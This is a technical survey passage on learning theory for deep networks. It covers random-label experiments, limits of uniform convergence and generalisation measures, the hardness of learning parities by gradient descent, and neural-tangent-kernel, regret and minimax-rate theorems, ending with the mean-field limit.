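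The weighted bound is valid for any prior the theorist chooses before seeing the data, but it is useful only if that prior favours a network that fits. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue that past experience alone can't justify the choice, because learning a prior from earlier problems also requires a prior. They propose a version of Solomonoff's prior that favours programs that are short given the information already available. They also offer evidence, which they describe as preliminary, that modern AI systems roughly approximate this prior.

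### Networks that fit random labels

An experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) made it much harder to argue that gradient descent reaches only a small part of the class and that counting the whole class is therefore too pessimistic. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 training photographs in ten categories, with a random one. The new labels had no relation to the images, so a network could fit them only by memorising them. The table gives the results without weight penalties or altered copies of the images.

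| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The optimiser settings were the same for the true and random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer on the random ones. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, a network reached 95.20% training accuracy on about a million random labels.

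A bound on the gap between test and training error has the same value for true and random labels if it depends only on the architecture, the training algorithm and the number of examples. The Inception network's gap is 90 percentage points on random labels, so the bound must be at least 90 points for true labels too, where the actual gap is 14 points.

Uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the trained network's loss, has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that it is a property of the algorithm and does not depend on the labels. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) adds that stability proofs require a global limit on how steeply the loss can change, which is unavailable for non-convex losses.

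This is consistent with learning theory. Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017), in *Generalization in Deep Learning*, explain that a small class of functions is sufficient but not necessary for a small generalisation gap. The gap depends only on the data distribution, the training set and the function that training produced. The proof also has to allow for the other functions in the class.

Fitting noise also puts a lower limit on the gap between training error and error on new data. If even the best predictor is wrong on 5% of examples, a network with no training errors has a gap of at least 5 percentage points, however much data it was trained on. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, conclude that bounds on the gap must be vacuous in such cases. That seems too strong, since a proof that the error is at most 6% would still be informative.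 But no valid bound on the gap can shrink to zero in these cases as the data grow.

A common response is that gradient descent tends to find the simplest network that fits the data. For linear models with at least as many features as examples, it provably finds the perfect fit with the smallest weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems concern the size of a class of models, and say they know of no theorem connecting an individual model's simplicity to its performance on new data. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random signs. Adding the same fixed function to every member of a class leaves this measure unchanged, however complicated the added function is. A bound based on it therefore can't give a better guarantee for functions just because they are simple.

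### Shrinking the class to what training produces

The union bound is an instance of uniform convergence, the strategy of bounding the gap for every member of a class at once. After the random-label experiment, many theorists tried to apply this strategy to smaller classes, such as networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, narrowed the class as far as possible, to only the predictors that training produces on typical data sets, and showed that even this class can be too large to give a useful bound.

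Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which determine the label $y = \pm 1$, and $D$ coordinates of random noise, where $D$ is much larger than the number of training examples $m$. One pass of gradient descent, starting from zero weights, aligns the classifier correctly with the signal. It also sets the weights on the noise coordinates to the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

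An input's score is the classifier's output multiplied by the right label, so a positive score means a correct answer. The signal adds 4 to every input's score. On a training example, the noise adds about 32 more, because the weights contain that example's own noise. On a new example, the noise adds a random amount around 0, with a standard deviation of about 1 if $D = 1{,}000\,m$. New examples therefore score about 4, and the classifier gets fewer than one in 10,000 of them wrong.

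Next, we reverse the sign of all the noise in the training set but keep the signal and the labels. The noise now contributes about −32, the scores fall to about −28, and the classifier gets every example wrong. But the reversed data set is exactly as probable as the original, because the noise is symmetric around zero.

A two-sided uniform convergence bound limits the gap between loss and risk for every classifier in the class, on all but a fraction $\delta$ of data sets. If $\delta$ is at most a quarter, the bound holds on both a random training set and its reversal with probability at least one half. The classifier trained on the original set has a risk close to 0 but a loss of 1 on the reversal, so the bound can't be much below 1.

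Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with 100,000 hidden units that learned to distinguish points on two spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. They moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network got all of these points wrong, although its error on random test points was low and kept falling as they added training data. This result is experimental, unlike the theorem for the linear classifier.

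They also tested published bounds that depend on the size of the weights. In five-layer networks trained on one example at a time to read handwritten digits, the test error fell roughly as $m^{-0.43}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples. The bounds grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$, because the weights moved further from their starting values with more data. At these rates, ten times as much data cuts the error by a factor of 2.7 and makes the bounds almost five times as large. The bounds scaled better with $m$ when each training step used a larger batch.

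The theorem does not cover training with an explicit penalty on large weights, and it applies only to two-sided bounds. A performance guarantee needs only a one-sided bound, which shows that the risk is not far above the training loss. Ebtekar and colleagues note that one-sided bounds can't fail in this way, because every classifier in the restricted class has a tiny risk. But this doesn't give a usable guarantee, because a theorist must first prove that the risk is tiny. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that one-sided uniform convergence fails in a linear regression problem where learning succeeds, if the class contains all weight vectors no longer than the learned one.

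### Why no formula is tight everywhere

Other theorists have looked for a formula that takes a trained network and its training set and returns a good estimate of the risk. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks and found surprising failures as well as some promising candidates. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures across many experimental settings and found that each measure always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one setting.

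*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that when the class is large relative to the data, no formula can accurately estimate a network's risk from the network and its training set for all algorithms and all distributions. Suppose the networks in the class can label $d$ inputs in every possible way, and the learner sees half of these inputs with their labels and returns a network $h$ that fits them. If $h$ is the true source of the labels and the algorithm returns $h$ whenever $h$ fits, the risk is 0. If the labels came from coin tosses and $h$ is an arbitrary fit, $h$ is wrong on about half of the unseen inputs, so its risk is about 1/4. The formula gives the same estimate in both cases because the network and training set are the same, so it must be off by at least about 1/8 in one of them. The theorem shows that every formula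 is off by this much on about half of the combinations of algorithm and distribution in at least one of the two cases.

A formula that also accounts for the training algorithm could distinguish these cases, but if the algorithm learns some of the possible targets well, no formula can estimate its error accurately on all of them. One example is parity functions, which output whether the number of ones in a chosen subset of the input bits is odd or even. Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learned parity has a risk of either 0 or 1/2. If the data fit both possibilities, any estimate is off by at least 1/4 in one of them. Gastpar and colleagues study deterministic algorithms that favour certain parities and train on at least six examples, but no more examples than input bits. For every formula, there is a parity on which the estimate is off by at least 1/4 with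 probability at least 0.32.

These theorems assume that no algorithm could learn every distribution under consideration from the available examples. A bound can still be tight if it applies only to a stated set of distributions, or if it assumes enough about the algorithm to rule out the kind of learning that causes the problem. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers may not consider it important for a bound to be tight in every case. A held-out test set avoids the problem. With 10,000 fresh examples, it measures any network's error to within 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence. But this measurement is possible only after training, and it gives no reason to expect the next network to do well.

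### When training cannot find the target

UCRL2 and posterior sampling can compute the best policy for any MDP they consider, but finding the network weights with the lowest training loss is NP-hard, as Abbe and Sandon recall in *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018). No algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every data set unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This is a worst-case result, and the networks in the random-label experiment still fitted their training data easily, partly because they had many more weights than examples and therefore many perfect fits.

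Abbe and Sandon also prove a limitation on new data that is specific to training by gradient descent. Inputs are random strings of $n$ bits, each coded as +1 or −1. The label is the parity of a secret subset of the positions, meaning the product of the bits in that subset. Gradient descent fails to learn this label, even though a network of moderate size can compute any parity. The data are not the obstacle, because each example gives one linear equation, so a little more than $n$ examples are enough to identify the subset, and elimination solves the system quickly.

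The reason lies in the gradient. For a target $F$ and the squared loss, the average slope with respect to a single weight $\theta$ is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[f(X)\,\frac{\partial f(X)}{\partial\theta}\Big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[F(X)\,\frac{\partial f(X)}{\partial\theta}\Big].$$

Only the second term depends on the target. It is the correlation between the target and a function determined by the current network. Different parities have zero correlation, so the squared correlations of any function with all $2^n$ parities add up to at most that function's mean square. If the mean square is 1 and $n = 100$, the average squared correlation is at most $2^{-100}$, and a typical correlation is no larger than about $10^{-15}$. The gradient is therefore almost identical for all secret subsets, and a tiny amount of noise hides the difference. After a polynomial number of steps, the weights have nearly the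 same distribution as if the labels had been random, and the network does no better than guessing.

The general version of the argument uses a quantity called cross-predictability,

$$\mathrm{Pred} = \mathbb{E}_{F,F'}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_X\, F(X)F'(X)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $F$ and $F'$ are two targets drawn independently from the same distribution. For parities it equals $2^{-n}$. If it shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$, gradient-based training of polynomial-size networks fails within a polynomial number of steps, subject to a condition on noise or memory. For gradient descent on the average loss, exponentially small random noise in the updates is enough. For stochastic gradient descent, the theorem requires noise or a limit on how much memory the update can use for each example.

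Some such condition is necessary, because Abbe and Sandon show that exact stochastic gradient descent can learn parities from a carefully constructed starting point. They also claim that training from ordinary random weights fails even without added noise. In a small experiment, they trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 images of 13-by-13 grids, labelled by whether the number of black squares was odd or even. The network fitted the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Gaussian elimination would have needed little more than 169 examples.

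Parities of a few bits are easier to learn. For three bits out of 100, the cross-predictability is 1/161,700, and gradient descent can learn such targets if the first layer already computes all products of three bits. Abbe and Sandon expect typical image labels to be even easier, because they correlate with simple features. For example, the top left pixel is sky blue more often in photographs of outdoor scenes than in others, and a random network is likely to compute something related to whether that pixel is sky blue. Theorists have proved that gradient descent succeeds for several other kinds of target.

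### What a useful theorem has to mention

The parity result shows that a guarantee for gradient descent must restrict the targets, even if the architecture can express all of them. Unlimited computing power would not remove this requirement. Ebtekar and colleagues count the yes-or-no labellings of a finite set of inputs. Of those that agree with the training data, exactly half assign "yes" to any given new input, so a bound on the risk needs an assumption about where the data come from.

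Specifying the data and the architecture is still not enough to prove that a trained network will do well on new data. Zhang and colleagues construct a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights that can fit any labels on $n$ inputs of $d$ numbers each. For all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, training and test sets together, this network has 123,072 weights. Some setting of these weights labels all 50,000 training images correctly and all 10,000 test images wrongly. A theorem about every network that fits the training data would have to cover this one too. Excluding it requires specifying the training procedure as well and proving that gradient descent reaches different weights.

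## What can be proved when the weights barely move during training?

If a network is wide enough, gradient descent can fit the training data while moving each weight only slightly from its random starting value. Over such short distances, the network's output is almost linear in the weights. This makes the loss almost convex, so the regret proof for gradient descent on convex losses almost applies. Theorists call this the lazy regime, and they have proved regret bounds and excess-risk bounds for deep networks in it.

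### Why width makes a network nearly linear

Near the starting weights $w_0$, a tangent approximates the network:

$$f(x;w) \approx f(x;w_0) + \langle \nabla f(x;w_0),\, w-w_0\rangle.$$

Here $\nabla f(x;w_0)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, taken at $w_0$. The right side is linear in $w$, though it may be a complicated function of $x$. A loss that is convex in the output is therefore also convex in the weights of this linearised network.

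To see the effect of width, take a network with one layer of $m$ hidden units,

$$f(x;w) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^{m} a_r\,\sigma(\langle w_r, x\rangle),$$

where each $a_r$ is +1 or −1 and stays fixed. The slope of the output with respect to one unit's weights is of order $1/\sqrt m$. If every unit's weights move by $1/\sqrt m$ in the direction that helps, the output changes by about $m \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt m} = 1$, which is enough to fit a typical label. The linear approximation misses the effect of curvature, which is about $\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\cdot\big(\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\big)^2$ per unit, or $1/\sqrt m$ in total. With 10,000 units, each unit's weights move by about 0.01, the output changes by about 1, and the approximation is off by about 0.01. This calculation assumes that $\sigma$ is smooth. The slope of the ReLU jumps at zero, so its approximation error shrinks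 more slowly as the width grows.

### How fast each part of the error disappears

The neural tangent kernel compares two inputs through their slopes at the start of training:

$$K(x,x') = \langle \nabla f(x;w_0),\, \nabla f(x';w_0)\rangle.$$

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a small gradient step on $x'$ changes the network's output at $x$. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced it in 2018. They proved that the kernel stays constant during training if the network is infinitely wide, as Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) recount in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*.

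Suppose the loss is half the sum of the squared errors $e_i = f(x_i;w) - y_i$ on the training examples. Let the steps be infinitely small, so that time $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Gradient descent moves the weights at the rate $-\sum_i e_i \nabla f(x_i;w_0)$. To find out how fast the error on example $j$ changes, multiply this rate by the slopes at $x_j$:

$$\frac{de_j}{dt} = -\sum_i K(x_j,x_i)\,e_i, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{de}{dt} = -Ke,$$

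where $K$ now stands for the table of kernel values for all pairs of training examples. An eigenvector of $K$ is a pattern of errors that $K$ merely rescales, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the scaling factor. Any set of errors is a sum of such patterns. The amount $c$ of each pattern obeys $dc/dt = -\lambda c$, so it decays exponentially:

$$c(t) = c(0)\,e^{-\lambda t}.$$

For example, suppose there are two training examples with similar inputs, and

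$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 0.505 & 0.495\\ 0.495 & 0.505\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalue is 1 for errors that are equal on the two examples and 0.01 for errors that are equal and opposite. At time 5, $e^{-5}$ (0.7%) of the shared error remains, compared with $e^{-0.05}$ (95%) of the opposite error. If the right answers are 1 and 0 and both outputs start at 0, the outputs at time 5 are about 0.52 and 0.47. Their average is close to the correct value of 0.5, but they are still nearly equal. The opposite error doesn't fall below 1% of its initial size until about time 460.

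The same equation describes how the prediction for a new input changes when that input replaces $x_j$. The kernel, the training set and the starting output therefore determine everything the linearised network learns. Training it amounts to running a kernel method, a classical technique that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs.

### Fitting any training set

Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved that a finite deep network behaves similarly enough for training to succeed. They consider $L$ hidden layers of $m$ ReLU units each and $n$ training inputs of length 1, no two of which are closer than $s$. If $m$ exceeds a certain polynomial in $n$, $L$ and $1/s$, gradient descent from random weights very probably brings the squared training loss below any chosen $\varepsilon$. The number of steps grows only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so each further decimal place of accuracy takes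 the same number of steps. The result also holds for stochastic gradient descent, and versions of it hold for classification and for convolutional and residual networks.

The proof doesn't require the network to be exactly linear. It shows that, in a ball around the starting weights, the squared length of the gradient is at least a positive constant multiple of the loss. So the ball contains no point like $(0,0)$ in the two-weight network $f(x) = abx$, where the gradient is zero but the loss is positive. The proof also shows that the gradient changes slowly enough for a small step to lower the loss roughly as the gradient predicts. The loss then shrinks by a constant fraction in every step, the steps get shorter with it, and the weights never leave the ball.

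The theorem allows any labels of bounded size, including random labels that the network memorises, so it can't by itself guarantee anything about performance on new data. Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their polynomials are very large. They do not write out the powers, but Chen and colleagues give a version in which the width must be at least of order $n^{24}L^{12}/s^8$, ignoring logarithmic factors. For ten training examples, the first factor alone is $10^{24}$. In experiments with image classifiers of ordinary size, the weights often left the ball that the theory allows, yet the gradient remained large wherever the loss was high. The theorem's conclusions may therefore hold in many more cases than its proof covers.

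### A regret bound for deep networks

Chen and colleagues convert the near-linearity of wide networks into a regret bound. They call a loss $\varepsilon$-nearly convex on a set if, for all $w$ and $u$ in the set,

$$\ell(u) \;\ge\; \ell(w) + \langle \nabla\ell(w),\, u-w\rangle - \varepsilon.$$

The tangent may now rise above the graph, but by no more than $\varepsilon$. In the regret proof for gradient descent, the line that uses convexity becomes

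$$\ell_t(w_t)-\ell_t(u) \;\le\; \langle g_t,\, w_t-u\rangle + \varepsilon,$$

and nothing else changes. The regret is at most the old bound plus $\varepsilon T$.

The method works with any algorithm that has a regret bound for convex losses. In each round, it gives the algorithm the tangent to the network's loss at the current weights $w_t$, which is linear and therefore convex, in place of the loss itself. The algorithm must keep the weights within a distance $R$ of their starting values. For gradient descent the replacement makes no difference, because the loss and its tangent have the same gradient at $w_t$. The learner runs online gradient descent on the network's loss and moves the weights back within distance $R$ if a step takes them outside it. The same argument covers mirror descent, follow-the-perturbed-leader and adaptive methods such as Adagrad, each with its own regret bound.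 Earlier work had analysed different optimisers separately.

For a network with one hidden layer and a smooth $\sigma$, the result is

$$R_T \;\le\; 3CGR\sqrt{T} + \frac{2CGR^2}{\sqrt m}\,T,$$

where $C$ limits the slope and curvature of $\sigma$, and $G$ limits how steeply the loss changes with the output. Let $C = G = R = 1$ and $m = 10{,}000$. After 10,000 rounds the bound is $300 + 200 = 500$, or 0.05 per round. After a million rounds it is $3{,}000 + 20{,}000$, or 0.023 per round. However long the network trains, the bound on average regret never falls below 0.02. Lowering this floor to 0.002 requires a million hidden units.

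For deep ReLU networks the floor falls more slowly. If the network has one output, the regret is at most of order

$$\frac{k^3 G L}{s}\sqrt{T} \;+\; \frac{k^4 G L^{5/2}}{s^{4/3}\,m^{1/6}}\,T,$$

apart from logarithms of the width. The integer $k$ sets the size of the comparator class. Halving the second term takes 64 times the width. For any fixed network this bound grows in proportion to $T$, so it isn't sublinear. It grows like $\sqrt T$ only if the width grows at least like $T^3$, which means that someone must choose the network to suit the length of the run. The theorem also requires a width of order $p^{3/2}k^{36}L^{18}/s^8$ for inputs of $p$ numbers, again without logarithms. With $k = 10$, the factor $k^{36}$ is $10^{36}$.

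### How good the comparators are

The comparators all lie in a ball whose radius $R$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$, so they might all be poor predictors. Chen and colleagues therefore define the interpolation dimension of a class as the largest $k$ such that, for any $k$ inputs at least $s$ apart and any labels between −1 and 1, some member of the class fits the labels as closely as required. The VC dimension requires only one set of $k$ inputs that the class can label in every way. Straight-line classifiers in the plane have a VC dimension of 3, but when three points lie on a line, they can't give the middle point a different label from the outer two, so their interpolation dimension is 2.

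With the required width, the ball has an interpolation dimension of at least $k$, so the best network in it can fit any $k$ sufficiently different examples, even though its weights are close to their random initial values.

This assurance is rather weak over a long run. If the losses lie between 0 and 1 and all factors other than $k$ and $T$ equal 1, the first term of the deep bound falls below $T$ only after $k^6$ rounds. For $k = 10$ that is a million rounds, and the interpolation dimension guarantees a good fit to only ten of them. The best comparator may also do well on the remaining rounds, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

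Chen and colleagues illustrate the advantage over an explicit list with the $2^k$ Boolean functions of $\log_2 k$ bits. An algorithm that keeps a weight for each function has regret of order $\sqrt{kT}$ but must store $2^k$ weights. A network with interpolation dimension $k$ can compete with all of them using time and memory polynomial in $k$, but its regret has a larger polynomial factor. They note that this particular problem also has an efficient method with a list, which learns each of the $k$ entries in the function's table separately.

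### Controlling a system with a network

The bound extends to a form of control. In each of $T$ episodes, a system goes through $N$ steps according to

$$x_{j+1} = A_j x_j + B_j u_j + z_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the system's state, $u_j$ is the controller's action and $z_j$ is a disturbance that an adversary may choose within a fixed limit. The tables $A_j$ and $B_j$ can differ from step to step and from episode to episode. The effects of past states must die out exponentially, and the costs must be convex.

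The controller is a network that takes the past disturbances as input and returns the next action. Most controllers take the current state as input, which depends on their own earlier actions. Because the disturbances don't depend on the actions, the states are linear functions of the actions and the cost of an episode is convex in them. The reduction then applies with one episode as one round. The network can reproduce the best sequence of actions for any single episode, and the regret is at most of order $N^{10}\sqrt T + N^{12}T/m^{1/6}$, up to factors that depend on the depth, the costs, the disturbances and the numbers of states and actions. For ten-step episodes ($N=10$), the first term alone keeps the bound on average regret above 1 until episode $10^{20}$.

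The controller doesn't have to explore, because it learns $A_j$ and $B_j$ after every step, so it can calculate each disturbance and work out how any other setting of its weights would have performed. In neural bandit problems, the learner sees the reward only for the action it took, so it can't do this calculation.

### Bounds on new data

*Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar, 2024) assumes that a linear classifier on the initial gradients $\nabla f(x;w_0)$ separates the two classes with margin $\mu$. Under this assumption, the paper proves that smooth networks trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss have an expected test loss of at most order $e^{O(L)}/(\mu^2 n)$ after about $n$ steps. Earlier bounds for deep networks of similar width fell only like $1/\sqrt n$ and grew with the width.

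The proof bounds the average gap between test and training loss by $2.2/n$ times the sum of the training losses over all steps. Unlike the uniform stability that Zhang and colleagues criticised, this sum depends on the labels, and is larger when a network takes longer to fit them. The required width is only polynomial in $\log(n)/\mu$, but the degree of the polynomial rises with depth. The condition on the width also contains the factor $(6\rho)^{6L+4}$, where $\rho$ is the distance from the initial weights to some weights that fit the data. With three hidden layers and $\rho = 1$, this factor is about $10^{17}$.

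For regression with noisy labels, theorists describe the problem with two numbers, the target's smoothness $\beta$ and the kernel's capacity $\gamma$. The kernel, averaged over the distribution of inputs, has eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, each with a function $\varphi_i$. Kernel gradient descent learns the target's component along $\varphi_i$ at a speed proportional to $\lambda_i$, as in the example with two inputs. A target $\sum_i c_i\varphi_i$ has smoothness $\beta$ if $\sum_i c_i^2/\lambda_i^{2\beta}$ is finite, so a smoother target has less weight on the functions that training learns slowly. The capacity, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly the eigenvalues decrease. A value of 1 is always valid, and smaller values correspond to a faster decrease.

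These numbers determine when training should stop. After $T$ steps of size $\eta$, the unlearned part of the target contributes an error of order $(\eta T)^{-2\beta}$, and fitted noise contributes about $(\eta T)^\gamma/n$ if the target is smooth enough. The two are equal when $\eta T = n^{1/(2\beta+\gamma)}$, and the excess risk is then of order

$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+\gamma)}.$$

This rate is minimax-optimal, meaning no learning method has a better worst-case rate over all problems with the same $\beta$ and $\gamma$. With $\beta = 1/2$, $\gamma = 1$ and 10,000 examples, the right stopping time is 100 and each contribution is 0.01, ignoring constants.

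### The 2026 theorems

This rate was proved for kernel methods before it was proved for standard deep networks. In 2021, Nitanda and Suzuki showed that networks with one hidden layer can match it, but their proof needed a width exponential in $n$. In 2024, Nguyen and Mücke reduced the required width to a polynomial in $n$ for gradient descent. In both proofs, the kernel of a finite network is a sum of independent random contributions, one from each hidden unit. In a deep network, the contributions are no longer independent, because the slope for each weight depends on weights in other layers.

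Two papers from June 2026 avoid the problem by comparing the trained network directly with gradient descent on the infinite-width kernel. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, treat networks with smooth, bounded activations, such as the sigmoid. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*, treat ReLU networks. Both proofs split the distance between the trained network and the target into four parts:

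- the distance from the network to its own linearisation;
- the distance from this linearisation to gradient descent on the finite network's kernel;
- the distance from there to gradient descent on the infinite-width kernel;
- the distance from that idealised learner to the target, which classical results already bound.

For the third part, they prove that if two kernels differ by at most $\Delta$ on every pair of inputs, their predictions differ by at most a constant times $(\eta T)^2\Delta$. For smooth networks on inputs of $d$ numbers, the squared distance between the network and the infinite-width learner is then of order $C^L d\,(\eta T)^4/m$, where $C$ depends on the activation. In the case with 10,000 examples, $(\eta T)^4$ is $10^8$, so reducing the squared distance to 0.01 takes a width of order $10^{10}\,C^L d$. For ReLU networks the squared distance shrinks only like $m^{-1/3}$,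 and the width must be of order $10^{30}L^{14}$.

Stochastic gradient descent also reaches the optimal rate. In the smooth case it adds an error of order $\eta$, so the steps must be smaller, and the width in the example rises to $10^{12}$ times $C^L d$. The table compares the main theorems, omitting constants and logarithms.

| Theorem | Network and training | Assumptions | Sufficient width | Guarantee |
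|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Deep ReLU; gradient descent or SGD | Inputs at least $s$ apart | Polynomial in $n$, $L$, $1/s$ | Training loss below $\varepsilon$ in about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps, times a polynomial |
| Chen and colleagues | Deep ReLU; online convex methods | Any sequence; convex loss in the output | $p^{3/2}k^{36}L^{18}/s^8$ | Regret $k^3L\sqrt T/s + k^4L^{5/2}T/(s^{4/3}m^{1/6})$ |
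| Taheri and colleagues | Deep smooth; gradient descent | Noiseless classes with kernel margin $\mu$ | Polynomial in $\log(n)/\mu$ | Test loss $e^{O(L)}/(\mu^2n)$ |
| Zhou and colleagues | Deep smooth; gradient descent | Smoothness $\beta$, capacity $\gamma$, $2\beta+\gamma>1$ | $C^L d\,n^{(2\beta+4)/(2\beta+\gamma)}$ | Excess risk $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+\gamma)}$ |
| Zhou and colleagues | Deep smooth; SGD | The same | $C^L d\,n^{(2\beta+5)/(2\beta+\gamma)}$ | The same rate, on average over SGD's random choices |
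| Zhou and colleagues | Deep ReLU; gradient descent | The same | The larger of $L^{22}d^3n^{7/(2\beta+\gamma)}$ and $L^{14}n^{(6\beta+12)/(2\beta+\gamma)}$ | The same rate |

A bound with an optimal rate can still be too large to be useful. Both gradient descent theorems multiply the excess risk by $\log^4(n/\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this factor is about 22,000, which raises the 0.01 in the example to 222. Always predicting zero has an excess risk of at most 0.5 in this setting. Even if every hidden constant were 1, the bound would not fall below 0.5 until there were about five trillion examples.

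The kernel approximation can be good at much smaller widths. In the smooth-network paper, Zhou and colleagues trained networks with 64 to 512 units per layer on a simple function of five inputs. As the width grew, the networks' predictions and test error moved closer to those of the infinite-width kernel.

Most of these excess-risk theorems assume independent examples. Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026), in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*, allow dependent examples if the dependence fades exponentially over time. They combine many small networks in parallel. If the target has $p$ derivatives, in a suitable sense, and the inputs have $d$ dimensions, the error falls almost as fast as $n^{-2p/(2p+d)}$. With $p = 1$ and $d = 10$, halving the error takes about 64 times as much data. If the inputs lie on a two-dimensional surface, the rate depends on the surface's dimension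 instead, and halving the error takes about four times as much data.

### Fixed features, complete proofs

The main objection to all these theorems is that they describe a kernel method. The kernel depends on the architecture and the random initialisation but not on the labels. Training therefore reweights features that were fixed at initialisation, whereas much of the success of practical networks is thought to come from learning features.

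The 2026 proofs are an extreme case because, in the infinite-width limit, only the last hidden layer learns. The earlier layers act as a fixed random transformation of the input, so depth affects the guarantee only through the shape of the kernel. This happens because both papers start the last hidden layer as two identical halves whose contributions to the output cancel, which makes the initial output and the slopes for all earlier layers zero. Kohler and colleagues study networks whose relevant inner weights stay close to their starting values, and similarly conclude that learning the inner weights "is not important" for the rates they prove.

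The rate's minimax optimality doesn't answer the objection, because it applies to targets described by their smoothness relative to this kernel. A learner that adapts its features may do far better on targets with another kind of structure. For labels that depend on the parity of two out of $d$ bits, Taheri and colleagues report that kernel-regime guarantees need about $d^2$ examples, while training with large steps needs only about $d$. Similarly, when a target is a composition of functions that each depend on only a few variables, networks that minimise the training loss exactly can learn it at a rate that doesn't depend on the total number of input variables. According to Kohler and colleagues, nobody knows whether gradient descent can achieve this rate with a network size and number of steps that grow only polynomially with the number of examples.

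The kernel theorems have the advantage of covering every source of error in a trained network. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* that analyses of a whole class of networks often assume training minimises the loss exactly, which sets the optimisation error to zero. An approximation theorem may show that good weights exist without showing that training finds them. The 2026 theorems specify the starting weights, the step size and the number of steps, and bound the resulting network's approximation, estimation and optimisation errors. They also compare the network with the best possible predictor, whereas the regret theorem compares it only with other networks near the same starting point.

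The proofs are this complete because the kernel hardly changes. They can treat thousands of steps as repetitions of one linear update and take the last part of the argument from classical statistics. A proof for a network that learns its features has to control the same errors while the kernel changes with the weights.

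## What can be proved when the network learns its own features?

Theorists have proved that gradient descent learns some targets from far fewer examples than a fixed kernel needs, because the network adapts its features to the target. Most of these theorems cover narrower cases than the lazy-regime theorems do. They usually assume one hidden layer, inputs made of independent random numbers, and a target with a known kind of structure.

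### Why the kernel equation is no longer enough

The two-weight network $f(x)=abx$ shows why a changing kernel makes proofs harder. With one example, $x=1$ and the right answer 1, its kernel is $K=a^2+b^2$. Gradient descent that starts at $a=b=0.1$ ends at $a=b=1$, so $K$ grows from 0.02 to 2. The error $e=ab-1$ still obeys $de/dt=-Ke$, but this equation no longer determines the error by itself, because $K$ changes too:

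$$\frac{dK}{dt} = -4e(1+e).$$

The two equations are enough for this tiny network. In a larger nonlinear network, the kernel's rate of change depends on a quantity that compares three inputs. That quantity's rate of change depends on another that compares four, and so on without end.

Theorists commonly get around this in two ways. Some let the width go to infinity in a way that still lets the features change. Others choose targets so simple that a few numbers describe the whole course of training.

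### Infinite width with moving features

The one-layer network in the lazy regime divided the sum over its $m$ hidden units by $\sqrt m$. The mean-field limit, which *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks* (2018) helped to establish, divides by $m$ instead:

$$f(x;w)=\frac1m\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\,\sigma(\langle w_r,x\rangle).$$

Each unit now has so little influence that its weights must move by about 1, rather than $1/\sqrt m$, to change the output by 1. The features therefore change no matter how wide the network is. As $m$ grows, the list of units turns into a probability distribution over possible units, and training moves this distribution.

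The network's output is an average over the distribution of its units, so a loss that is convex in the output is also convex in the distribution. That doesn't make training easy, because gradient descent can only shift units gradually and can't move probability directly from a bad unit to a good one somewhere else. *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (2018) proves that, with infinitely many units and unlimited time, training reaches a global minimum if it converges and the starting distribution is spread widely enough. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) point out in *SGD learning on neural networks* that analyses of this kind do not directly show how many steps training takes.

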